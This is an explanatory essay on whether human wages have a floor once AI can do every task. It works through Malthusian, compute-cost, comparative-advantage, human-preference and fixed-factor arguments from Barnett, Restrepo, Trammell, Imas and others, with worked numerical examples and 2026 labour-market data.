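# Is there a floor under human wages when AI can substitute for labour?

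## What would count as a floor under wages?

A wage floor is a level below which pay cannot fall, or cannot stay for long. The familiar kind is a legal minimum wage, but economists have also looked for floors that arise without any law, from the ordinary choices of workers and employers. From Adam Smith to Karl Marx, the classical economists assumed or argued that employers could hire as many people as they wanted for roughly the cost of keeping them alive, which made that cost a floor, though a low one.

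Industrial countries then grew rich, and the matter became less urgent there. Average wages rose even as machines took over one task after another. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that record but argues that it may not carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Barnett defines AGI as technology that can stand in for human workers in every task, including physical work and jobs nobody has invented yet. In the past, workers displaced by a machine could move to tasks it could not do. Under full automation, machines could do every task without human help, so displaced workers would have no such tasks to move to. People might still find jobs, since somebody will usually hire help that is cheap enough. The question is how low their pay might fall, and whether anything would keep it above the cost of staying alive.

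Wages have a floor only if someone acts differently once pay drops below a certain level, whether by quitting, by bidding for workers who have become cheap, or by taking an employer to court. High pay today is not evidence that anyone would do so. A floor can also be too low to live on, as it would be if the lowest daily wage were half the price of a day's food.

### What a wage is, and what it has to cover

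The *real wage* is what an hour or a day of work buys, measured in goods such as food and housing. Average hourly pay in the United States was 3.2% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but consumer prices were 3.7% higher, so the real wage had fallen by 0.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026). The choice of goods used to measure the real wage matters more the further ahead one looks. AI could make entertainment and manufactured goods very cheap while, as Barnett suggests, competition for land makes food more expensive. A wage that buys ten times as many films but half as much bread has risen by some measures, though it has fallen for someone trying to survive on it.

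The standard account of what decides the real wage starts from the *marginal product of labour*, the extra output from one more unit of work. If another worker would add $200 a day to a firm's output and the going wage is $150, hiring pays, and firms compete for workers until the gap closes. If the worker would add only $100, nobody hires at that wage. Barnett uses a common textbook formula for total output:

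Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here L is labour, K is capital (buildings, tools, machinery) and A is the level of technology, while a and b are positive numbers that add up to one or less. In a competitive market the wage is the rate at which Y grows as L grows:

wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

More capital or better technology raises the wage. Since a is less than one, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers it. A machine that can fully replace a worker counts as more labour here. The formula has no term for the income a worker needs to buy food.

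A worker's *reservation wage* is the lowest wage at which they will take a job instead of their best alternative. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, the economist Arthur Lewis gave the example of a family farm, which nobody leaves for a wage worth less than what they could consume by staying. When a person's reservation wage is above their marginal product, no employer can profitably hire them. A reservation wage can therefore keep recorded pay up by keeping people out of work, which is good for them only if their alternative is decent.

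*Subsistence* is the income a person needs to live. Physiological subsistence covers bare survival: enough calories, warmth and shelter. Conventional subsistence covers what a society regards as the minimum, which in a rich country includes much that people could survive without. Lewis thought that in overpopulated countries, rents would probably adjust to leave tenant farmers with just enough for conventional subsistence. Hunger and death enforce the physiological minimum, as explained below, while the conventional minimum depends on people voting or turning down work to protect a standard of living above what they need to survive.

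### A wage is not an income

A wage rate is the price of an hour of work. Yearly earnings are the wage rate times the hours worked that year, and income also includes money from other sources. At $20 an hour, a person who works 2,000 hours a year earns $40,000, and a person who works 500 hours earns $10,000. A person without a job earns nothing, however high the wage rate is.

Measures of pay diverge even in ordinary times. Real hourly pay in the United States fell over the year to September 2026, but real weekly pay did not change because the average working week grew by 0.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that yearly earnings can differ a lot from 52 times weekly pay, partly because of turnover and layoffs. Its averages cover only existing jobs, so someone who loses their only job drops out of the calculation. If most of the people losing jobs are badly paid, the average wage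 goes up.

Income can also hold up when wages fall. Barnett expects human wages to end up below subsistence in the long run but does not predict starvation, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. These might not reach everyone, since dividends go only to people who own shares. A government could keep its citizens fed even if wages fell almost to zero. It could also keep a generous minimum wage when hardly anyone had a job.

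### The Malthusian floor

The classical floor, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, works through births and deaths. Suppose a village has 100 workers, and its land and technology stay the same. Each worker earns 2 kg of grain a day, exactly enough to survive and raise a replacement. Let a in the formula above be one half. These numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

1. The workforce grows to 121. Each extra pair of hands adds less on the same land, and the wage falls to about 1.8 kg.
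2. That is not enough to live on. Deaths rise, births fall, and the workforce starts to shrink.
3. Labour becomes scarce relative to land, so the marginal product climbs and the wage climbs with it.
4. The shrinking stops when the village is back to 100 workers and the wage is back to 2 kg.

Conversely, pay above 2 kg lets more children survive, and when they grow up they bring the wage down again. In Barnett's description of the world before the Industrial Revolution, good farmland was scarce, technology improved too slowly to make up for growing populations, and wages sank to subsistence.

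The part about births is less certain than the part about deaths. Lewis, writing in the 1950s, found no evidence that birth rates ever rise with economic development, and in Western Europe they had been falling for eighty years. Death rates did respond, dropping from around 40 per thousand to around 12 as trade ended local famines, public health measures stopped the great epidemics and medical care spread. If births respond weakly or in the wrong direction, population has to adjust mainly through deaths. Even when births do fall, the workforce is not affected for about fifteen years.

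This floor supports the wage without protecting the workers. Pay in the village recovers because the village has lost 21 workers, but someone who looked only at the wage records would see a dip followed by a full recovery.

The mechanism also assumes that only people can do the work, which nobody used to need to state. Suppose the landowners can get machines that do everything a villager does, and that each machine costs the equivalent of 1 kg of grain a day to build and run. When a villager dies, a machine takes over the work, so labour never becomes scarce. The owners also add machines beyond those that replace the dead, because each one earns more than it costs as long as the wage is above 1 kg. They stop when people and machines together amount to 400 workers. By then the wage has fallen to 1 kg a day, and a villager needs 2 kg. Even if all the villagers starved, the wage would not recover,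 because the number of machines does not depend on human food.

Barnett argues more generally that once AGI can fully substitute for people, its energy needs set the lowest sustainable price of labour, and that these could be far below a human's. The argument depends on machines costing less than people. If a machine in the village cost 3 kg a day, no owner would use one when they could hire a person for 2 kg, and the old floor would remain. Technology also matters, since innovation outpaced population growth after the Industrial Revolution and wages rose well above subsistence.

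### The other candidates

If births and deaths cannot hold wages up, an economic or political floor might. An *economic floor* arises from the choices of workers, employers and buyers, without a law requiring it. A *political floor* is one that a government creates and enforces or pays for.

| Candidate | Why pay might stop falling | Kind | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a replacement machine | Employers prefer people while people are cheaper for the same work, and so bid their pay up towards the machine's cost | Economic | The wage, at a level that may be above or below subsistence |
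| Self-employment | People turn down jobs that pay less than they can make for themselves | Economic | Wage and income, for those with land or tools |
| Employers' own interest | Better-paid staff may cost less per unit of work done | Economic | The wage of those who get hired |
| Workers' solidarity | People without jobs refuse to undercut people who have them | Economic | The wage of those who get hired |
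| Minimum wage law | Employers face penalties for paying less | Political | The wage of those who get hired |
| Public payments | The government pays people whether or not they work | Political | Income |

The machine's cost acts as a ceiling on pay as well as a floor. The split between economic and political floors is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Whether people can work for themselves depends on who owns the land, which property law determines. Public payments can push wages up, because a person with some other income can afford to refuse a bad job.

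### Where things stand in late 2026

No economy is close to full automation. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can now complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Automation of physical work lags well behind. Construction, for example, scores low on labour economists' measures of exposure to AI, although those measures are based mostly on what language models can do and are a poor guide to what robots can do.

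The American labour market as a whole does not look like one in which machines have made people redundant. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 during the month. The low unemployment rate slightly overstates the market's strength, because the labour force shrank by a million people over the year, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Rainey also reported hourly pay growth of 3% and inflation of 3.7%, which means real wages are slipping, but we cannot tell from these totals whether AI is contributing. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment,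 because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

The clearest signs of change concern young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The study finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

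It is unclear how much of this AI caused. For young people, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. In national survey data for 2022 to 2024, the same comparison gives a gap of about 2 points, which is not clearly different from zero, against 13 in the payroll sample. France shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while firms that use AI intensively had not clearly changed their total headcount. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

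Pay has barely reacted to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, and no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in the jobs where AI is most useful. They also point out that wages tend to be sticky in the short run. Employers can freeze hiring quickly but rarely cut salaries as fast, so three and a half years of steady base pay is weak evidence for a floor.

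## What sets the human wage once machines can do every task?

When machines can do every task, an employer can always use them instead of hiring a person, so the cost of the machines limits what a person can earn. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a long-run model on this idea. Wages in the model depend on the value of *compute*, the computing capacity of all the economy's chips and data centres, together with the energy that AI uses for physical work.

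Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any given task, and that this amount eventually settles at a level above zero. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without a ceiling.

### From compute to wages

The amount of each type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the human labour on the task, Q is the compute firms use on it, and α is the compute needed to match one worker. If α for translation is 50 units, 100 units of compute do the work of two translators. α is infinite until AI can do the task. Within a task, people and machines are *perfect substitutes*, meaning that they can replace each other at a fixed rate, so more of one never makes the other more productive.

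Restrepo divides work by whether the economy can keep growing without more of it. *Bottleneck work* has to expand as the economy grows, or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, scientific research, logistics and national security. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

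Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. If only people produced energy while machines did everything else, energy production would stall as other sectors grew, because the number of people is limited. Each extra unit of energy would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to produce it, however much that was. Firms would then automate energy production. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify the compute, so people may keep doing it.

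For a worker who competes with machines, the wage settles at

wage = A · α

A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, which in a competitive market is also its price. α is the amount of compute needed for the most compute-intensive task the worker can do. Suppose translation takes 50 units of compute and nursing takes 200. Someone who can do both will nurse, because a nurse frees 200 units of compute for other uses, worth 200 · A. The nurse's wage can't fall below that amount, because an employer who offered less would lose the nurse to a rival, and it can't rise above it, because compute would then be cheaper.

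In supplementary work that firms have not automated, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker is only a ceiling on the wage. If potters earned more than that, workshops would buy the compute. Restrepo argues that this does not happen because so many people are available for the work that their pay stays too low to make automation worthwhile. Work that stays human is therefore not necessarily the safest, since the model guarantees a potter with no other skill only a wage above zero. A potter who can also do a job that machines do could earn the value of the compute saved there.

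### Why output grows and wages do not

In a hypothetical economy, ten workers do two tasks, both of which are bottlenecks. Output is the square root of X₁ · X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done, so doubling both doubles output. Any worker can do either task. Doing one worker's work takes 1 unit of compute in the first task and 4 in the second. Without compute, five people do each task, output is 5, and each worker earns 0.5.

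| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 1 | 0.4% |

The first 10 units of compute take over the first task, and the workers move to the second. As compute grows from 10 to 40 units, machines do more of the first task, which makes work on the second more valuable, and the wage doubles. At 40 units, compute becomes worth using on the second task as well. From then on, one more worker saves 4 units of compute worth 0.25 each, so the wage stays at 1 however much compute there is.

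The *labour share*, the fraction of total income that goes to wages, falls towards zero because total wages stay fixed while total income grows. Restrepo's upper limit on the share is the compute needed to replicate all workers, divided by the sum of that compute and the economy's actual compute. A generous estimate of the compute needed to replicate everyone alive is about 10²⁸ operations a second. Restrepo cites an estimate that total compute could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. If it did, workers would receive almost none of total income, even if each of them was better off than today.

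In this model, whether better AI lowers the wage depends on which tasks it improves at. If both tasks needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and the wage would not change. If only the second task became easier for machines, so that it took 1 unit instead of 4, the wage would fall back to its starting level of 0.5, but could not go lower. Restrepo proves a general version, using an argument about a zone without AI (discussed below), in which total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, although people with particular skills can lose.

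The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. The village in the previous section also depended on land, a *fixed factor* (an input that investment cannot increase), so each new machine added less than the one before. In the two-task economy, the ten-thousandth unit of compute adds as much as the hundredth, but it would add less if land or energy were also scarce.

Wages can even keep growing if AI also does scientific research. Restrepo extends the model so that research raises a technology level that multiplies all output. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and technology by only 10%, because ideas get harder to find. Output then grows by 30% a year. The formula implies that production workers' pay grows with technology, at 10%. The labour share still goes to zero, because output grows faster than pay.

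### Smooth and sudden transitions

How wages reach their long-run level depends on what holds automation back. In the table, the algorithms for both tasks existed from the start and compute was scarce. Restrepo finds that total wages rise continuously in this case. Pay for a given skill can fall for a while as machines take over the easier tasks within it, but the changes are gradual, and workers have time to move to other work. By the time machines take on the hardest task, the wage already equals the cost of the compute needed to do the work, so it doesn't jump.

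Now suppose compute is plentiful, at 1,000 units, but nobody knows how to automate the second task. All ten people work on that task, output is 100, and each person earns 5, ten times what they earned before AI. Once someone finds an algorithm for the second task, output rises from 100 to 260 and the wage falls from 5 to 1.

Workers lose 80% of their pay even though the economy is much richer. They had earned a premium because only they could do work that everything else depended on. Restrepo shows that when algorithms limit automation, automating the last task within a skill always causes a drop like this, while automating earlier tasks can raise or lower pay.

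The actual transition could combine the two cases, with automation delayed by a lack of algorithms in some occupations and a lack of chips in others. Rising pay in an occupation is weak evidence of a floor in either case, and in the second case pay is highest just before it collapses.

### What the wage would be in dollars

To turn the formula into an hourly wage, we need to know how much compute matches a worker and what that compute costs. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, though one later passage uses 10¹⁵ as the lower end. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, both round numbers assumed to keep the arithmetic simple.

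| Operations a second to match a brain | Chips needed | Implied hourly wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $300 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $3,000 |

This range is too wide to establish whether the wage would be very low or very high. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of a brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce. Tracking the signals between neurons takes far fewer operations than simulating the chemistry inside each cell. The brain may also be the wrong benchmark, because the α in the formula is the compute needed to do a job, and a program can do a job without copying the brain of the person who used to do it. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums with a tiny fraction of the computing power of the clerk's brain. But lifting patients also takes a robot and energy, which a count of operations leaves out.

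Today's chip price is also a poor stand-in for A. It reflects what firms can do with a chip now, when AI cannot do most jobs. If ten chips could replace any worker for $30 an hour, employers who pay more than that would all want chips at once, and chip rents would soar. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, though the figure dates from 2023. That is enough to match 100,000 brains at the estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second per brain, or 1,000 at 10¹⁸. Even if capacity has grown a thousandfold since then, it would match at most 100 million brains, far fewer than the number of workers. Early on, then, a machine that replaces a worker could cost much more than it would at today's prices.

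Later, as chips became plentiful, rents would fall until they reached Restrepo's A. There are already signs of both upward and downward pressure on rents. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell described Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months, because people run out of good uses for it that quickly. Patel replied that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. The same chip can do more valuable work now because it can run smarter models.

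### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists are relaxed about machines being able to do every task because of *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Say a robot can write ten reports or clean five rooms in an hour, and a person can write one report or clean two rooms. The robot is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a report. Total output is highest if the person cleans, at least as long as robot time is scarce.

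Maxwell Tabarrok applies comparative advantage to AI in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport have exposed ordinary workers to competition from vast numbers of more able people. Ordinary workers' incomes still rose, because a more able person can't work on an assembly line and give a lecture at the same time. Tabarrok expects AIs to face limits too, which would leave some work for people. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built an interactive tool that shows how people and AIs produce more together when people specialise, even if the AIs are far better at every task. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* makes the argument in terms of the opportunity cost of compute, meaning what else the compute could have done. If AI is extremely good at some tasks and only slightly better than people at others, it makes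 sense to use limited compute for the former and hire people for the rest.

Comparative advantage is a good argument that people will have something useful to do, but it does not show what they will earn. In the example, a person who cleans for an hour saves 24 minutes of robot time. If robots cost $10 an hour, that hour of cleaning is worth $4, and if they cost $1, it is worth 40 cents. Comparative advantage leads the person to clean in both cases. Whether 40 cents is enough to live on depends on what has happened to the price of food, which the principle does not predict. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection and adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

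Krier, who defends the argument from comparative advantage, has acknowledged that it is not enough to ensure that people flourish, and is optimistic about jobs only for the next 10 to 20 years. Noahpinion, another defender, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that well-paid jobs for everyone are possible however good AI gets, but complains that readers mistook this for a promise.

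Restrepo's reply goes further, to the trade between AI and people. In Ricardo's example, only one of the two countries has to specialise. If the other is big enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. An AI economy with abundant compute is like the big country, so it does some of every kind of essential work and leaves none to people alone. People still do what they are comparatively best at, but AI's costs determine the price they get for it.

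Tabarrok's historical comparison also leaves out how cheaply firms can copy AI. A talented newcomer to the labour market takes twenty years to raise and needs to eat, whereas firms can add copies of an AI for as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. One comment on Tabarrok's post considers an AI that could replace a person perfectly and use fewer physical resources than it takes to keep a person alive. People could then keep their comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Another commenter notes that AI may never need so few resources, but that Tabarrok gives no reason to rule it out, and Barnett thinks it could happen.

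Tabarrok also points out that workers have received 50 to 60% of national income for at least two centuries, despite constant automation. Trammell answers, in the interview with Patel, that nothing has yet been automated across its whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, about half the value still goes to labour, counting the people who made the machines and parts. We can therefore learn little from a long record of partial automation about what happens when the last human step disappears.

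Pay could fall below the level given by Restrepo's formula, which assumes that an employer can add a person to production at no extra cost. Patel suggests that future production lines will be designed for AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. Trammell compares this to processes in which one weak step spoils the whole product. That risk is now a reason to keep a careful human in charge of a job that AI could mostly do, but it becomes a reason to exclude humans once AI is more reliable. An employer would not hire a person to save $4 of robot time if doing so caused $5 of delays.

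Serôdio, by contrast, argues that frictions help keep people employed. Firms employ people because contracts cannot cover every situation, and because workers know things about their own effort and judgement that the firm cannot observe. Greater intelligence does not remove these problems. AI would have to replace the arrangements that firms have built around employees before firms could do without them. Serôdio notes that electrification took forty years to show up in productivity because factories had to be redesigned around it. This is a persuasive case for a slow transition, but a less persuasive one for a permanent wage floor, since a new company with only AI workers would not need most of those arrangements.

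### Would buyers still pay for a person?

The analysis so far assumes that buyers care only about the result. But some people want a human musician or nurse, and if no amount of compute can satisfy them, α is infinite for that work and the ceiling on pay no longer applies.

Restrepo doubts that any such work exists. Enough compute could make up in other ways for a machine's lack of human warmth. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Similarly, few parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. On this view, a preference for humans makes α large but still finite. People might keep such jobs for a long time, since replacing them would take a lot of compute, but the cost of that compute would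 still cap their pay.

The examples favour the conclusion. People do not go to a friend's concert for the best available sound, but patients go to a doctor mainly to get better and would probably accept whatever works.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) that demand of the second kind will grow. Imas defines a *relational sector* of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved, including teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy, hospitality and the arts. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend much of the money they have left over on this sector. Something similar happened with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. People can only eat so much, so as they got richer, spending and jobs moved elsewhere.

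In experiments, Imas and a co-author found that people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would be excluded from having it. In a later study, participants bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person and 21% to the value of one made by AI. Imas concludes that AI's involvement makes an object seem reproducible, even if only one copy exists. The result is evidence that people value human work in art, but it is weak evidence about the wages of childcare workers, because parents don't hire them to own something that others can't have.

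Imas also cites household spending. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. But restaurants and schools need human labour today whether or not customers care about it, so these figures don't show whether richer households want to be served by a person or just want the meal. In the interview with Patel, Imas says economists lack the data to tell, and someone would have to ask buyers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person in it.

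Trammell takes up the same question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins with a case in which human work does extremely well. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. That is a mild taste for human work, and nobody in this example needs it to live.

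Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, while K grows. Human services then rise from 9% of spending at K = 1 to 52% at K = 5 and 99% at K = 10. People have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, while an hour of human company is worth as much as before. The wage, measured in machine-made goods, rises from about 0.1 units to more than 800. If preferences had this form and kept it, wages would have a high floor.

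Trammell does not think they will stay that way, because people have kept inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people now buy cars and smartphones. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of new goods. Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, and that care, education and hospitality already employ tens of millions of Americans.

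This disagreement is about the labour share, but pay can be high even when that share is small. Singers are a tiny part of the economy today, as they were in medieval Mongolia, yet they can buy far more now. Trammell reports that wages in the American arts, entertainment and recreation industries come to less than 0.6% of GDP. In an economy a hundred times as large, 0.6% would be worth 60% of today's GDP, which is roughly what all American workers earn now. Imas claims only that the labour share will stay well above zero, not that it will stay as high as it is now.

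The argument about time gives more reason to worry about wages. Most human services take up the customer's time as well as the worker's, and richer people do not get more hours in the day. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, an evening at a human concert means giving up something better. Forethought's essay compares this to riding a horse, which most people would not go back to even if it were free. For reasons like this, Trammell thinks wages, as well as the labour share, could fall to zero. The argument is strongest for entertainment and taxis and weaker where the human relationship is the reason for spending the time, as with a godparent or a priest, though few people make a living from relationships like that.

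Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, gives a different reason why some work might stay human however cheap compute becomes, even if buyers don't prefer a human as such. Wong's idea is that AI learns from records, and no record contains first-hand experience, such as what it is like to sit with a frightened patient. In the model, every task uses some mix of knowledge that can be learned from records and skill that comes from lived experience, and AI has none of the experience-based skill no matter how much compute it uses.

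Whether that matters depends on how the skills combine. Suppose a task gives equal weight to both, and a worker has 100 units of book knowledge and 1 unit of experience. If the skills are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, one version of Wong's formula gives

output = 2 / (1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 2

When knowledge and experience are complements, an AI with no experience produces nothing, however much it knows. In another version, where the skills can substitute for each other, an AI with 100 units of knowledge and no experience produces an output of 25, which may be good enough if it is cheap. Wong calls the tasks in which the skills are complements a permanent floor, meaning a floor under the range of work that people do, which does not guarantee any particular wage. But Wong finds that, under certain conditions, the price of experience-based skill ends up higher than before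 AI because spending shifts towards tasks that only people can do.

All the permanent results in Wong's model depend on the assumption that AI has no experience-based skill of any kind. An AI that could learn even a little of this skill, from video of thousands of consultations or from treating patients and seeing how they fared, would produce something in every task, and cheaper compute would again put downward pressure on wages. Wong's main experimental evidence is a 2023 study in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a task that required interpreting an executive's interview alongside company data. The study shows only what one model could not do three years ago. Wong also finds that standard measures of exposure to AI mostly ignore the relational side of jobs. This is a useful warning about the measures, but it does not show that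 AI cannot do relational work.

Even if some work stays human, it needs buyers. When nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, demand for services provided by people depends mostly on what those owners want. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it finances more data centres. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and so end up owning most of it. Their spending on human services could be a tiny fraction of their income and still support many people, as the arts example shows, but they need not spread it across everyone who needs a job.

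## When would that wage fall below the cost of living?

In Restrepo's model, the wage does not fall as compute grows, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, wages can fall as the number of machines grows.

Barnett argued in January 2025 that human wages would probably fall below the cost of living eventually. Ordinary capital, such as factories and roads, might run short first. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If AI workers multiply much faster than the capital they depend on, one more worker adds little value, and wages could crash.

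The shortage might not last, though, because AI workers can also build factories and do research that makes everyone more productive. Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives, but he is pessimistic about what happens once there is nothing left to discover. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress has to slow down at some point, and from then on adding more machines to the same land lowers wages. Wages would stop falling at the cost of a machine's upkeep, which Barnett expects to be below a person's. Even if AI hardware used energy no more efficiently than a brain, an AI that never got tired or distracted would do more work with the same energy.

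Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses made without a model. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government.

The basic idea already appears in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early growth model by Hanson in which wages first rise as computers improve, but can later fall as fast as computer prices. Barnett was putting the case more firmly by October 2025, when he, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote in *Life after work* that economic theory suggests full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, although they expect other income to make most people much richer. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation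 as soon as possible.

### Constant and decreasing returns

*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when inputs grow in proportion. Under constant returns, doubling labour and capital doubles output. Barnett illustrates this with a second Earth identical to ours, including its land. Together, the two would produce twice as much as one, and nobody's wage would change. Under decreasing returns, doubling labour and capital less than doubles output, usually because land is fixed. Under increasing returns, output more than doubles, perhaps because people in a bigger economy can specialise more.

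The effect on wages also depends on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, machines can produce everything on their own, but people still contribute something slightly different, which becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful. The table shows how the wage changes as the number of machines grows and people's own productivity stays the same.

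| | Perfect substitutes | Close but imperfect substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing returns | Rises | Rises |
| Constant returns | Stays at a level that may be above or below today's | Rises |
| Decreasing returns | Falls | Could rise or fall |

Perfect substitution alone is therefore not enough to push wages down. Suppose output equals the number of people plus the number of machines. One more person then adds 1 unit whether there are ten machines or ten million. If output is instead the square root of that sum, returns are decreasing. One more person adds output at a rate of 0.25 units when people and machines total 4, and 0.05 units when they total 100.

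Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the locals, wages return to their old level once capital has grown to match the larger workforce. If their skills are different, the locals' total pay rises, although the locals who compete most directly with the newcomers may earn less.

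Wages can also rise while workers' share of income (the labour share) falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the share is above that level, more automation lowers it and raises wages. Using data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, they conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. This is reassuring for the near future, but it does not rebut Barnett's argument, because he expects constant returns to fail in the long run.

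The result in the bottom right cell of the table depends on land's share of income. The *elasticity of substitution* between people and machines measures how readily employers swap one for the other. If it is 20, a 1% rise in human pay relative to the cost of machines leads employers to cut the ratio of people to machines by about 20%. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, more machines raise wages as long as the elasticity is below 1 divided by land's share of income. If landowners receive 5% of income, that limit is 20, so wages fall only if people and machines are nearly interchangeable. If landowners receive 30%, the limit is about 3.3.

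### How crowded would the world have to get?

Adding land to the production formula shows how fast wages would fall:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Nᶜ

N is land or any other fixed factor. L counts people together with the machines that replace them perfectly, and K is all other capital. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and in a competitive market c is the share of income that goes to landowners. The wage is

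wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Nᶜ

If L and K both grow by a factor of s while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of sᵃ⁻¹⁺ᵇ, which equals s⁻ᶜ because the exponents add up to 1. If land's share is 10%, a thousandfold expansion multiplies the wage by 1,000⁻⁰·¹, or about one half.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and could survive on $2,000, or about $5.50 a day. The wage would have to fall by a factor of 30 to reach subsistence.

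| Land's share of income | Wage after a thousandfold expansion | Expansion that halves the wage | Expansion that cuts the wage thirtyfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 71% of its old level | 1 million times | 3 × 10²⁹ times |
| 10% | 50% | 1,000 times | 6 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 30% | 13% | 10 times | 84,000 times |

Land has only a weak effect on wages at its current share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5% and say it is not noticeably rising. They also note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If energy use grew in step with the number of machines, the economy could grow about 5,000-fold before it used as much energy as that sunlight provides. With a land share of 5%, the wage would by then have fallen by only about a third.

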